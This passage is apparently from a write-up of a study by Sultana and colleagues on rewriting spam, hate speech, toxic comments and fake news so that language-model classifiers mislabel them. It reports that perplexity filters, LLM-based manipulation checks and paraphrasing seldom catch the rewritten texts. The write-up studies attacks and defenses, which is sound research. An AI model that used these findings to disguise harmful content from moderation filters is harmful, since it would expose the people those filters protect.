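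The success rates are probably too high, because some of the rewritten texts no longer deserved their original label. A language model judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, but when Sultana and colleagues read the results, they found that rewritten hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive. Spam often had a placeholder in place of the link or phone number, and some rewritten fake news presented the claim as part of a fictional story. Llama-3-70B also gave high similarity scores to short fragments of the original, which may explain why the simpler attack seemed to do better on spam. On AdvGLUE, human readers rejected at least half of the altered texts, and a similar check here could lower the success rates considerably.

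Filters rarely caught the rewritten texts. A perplexity filter, which can expose unnatural trigger phrases, missed at least 91% of the texts from the fuller attack when its threshold allowed 1% false alarms. Sultana and colleagues also asked a language model to look for manipulation, and it missed at least 95%. Paraphrasing each text before classification restored the correct label for up to 25% of the spam but under 5% of the hate speech and toxic comments, partly because the paraphrase often softened the message further.

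Sultana and colleagues did not test whether labelled examples or explanations in the prompt would make the classifiers harder to fool. Examples of disguised spam might help a model recognise more of it, but the attack could then adapt to the new prompt. Testing this would require running the attack separately against a zero-shot prompt, an ordinary few-shot prompt and a few-shot prompt that explains every label. People would also need to confirm that the rewritten texts are still spam or hate speech.
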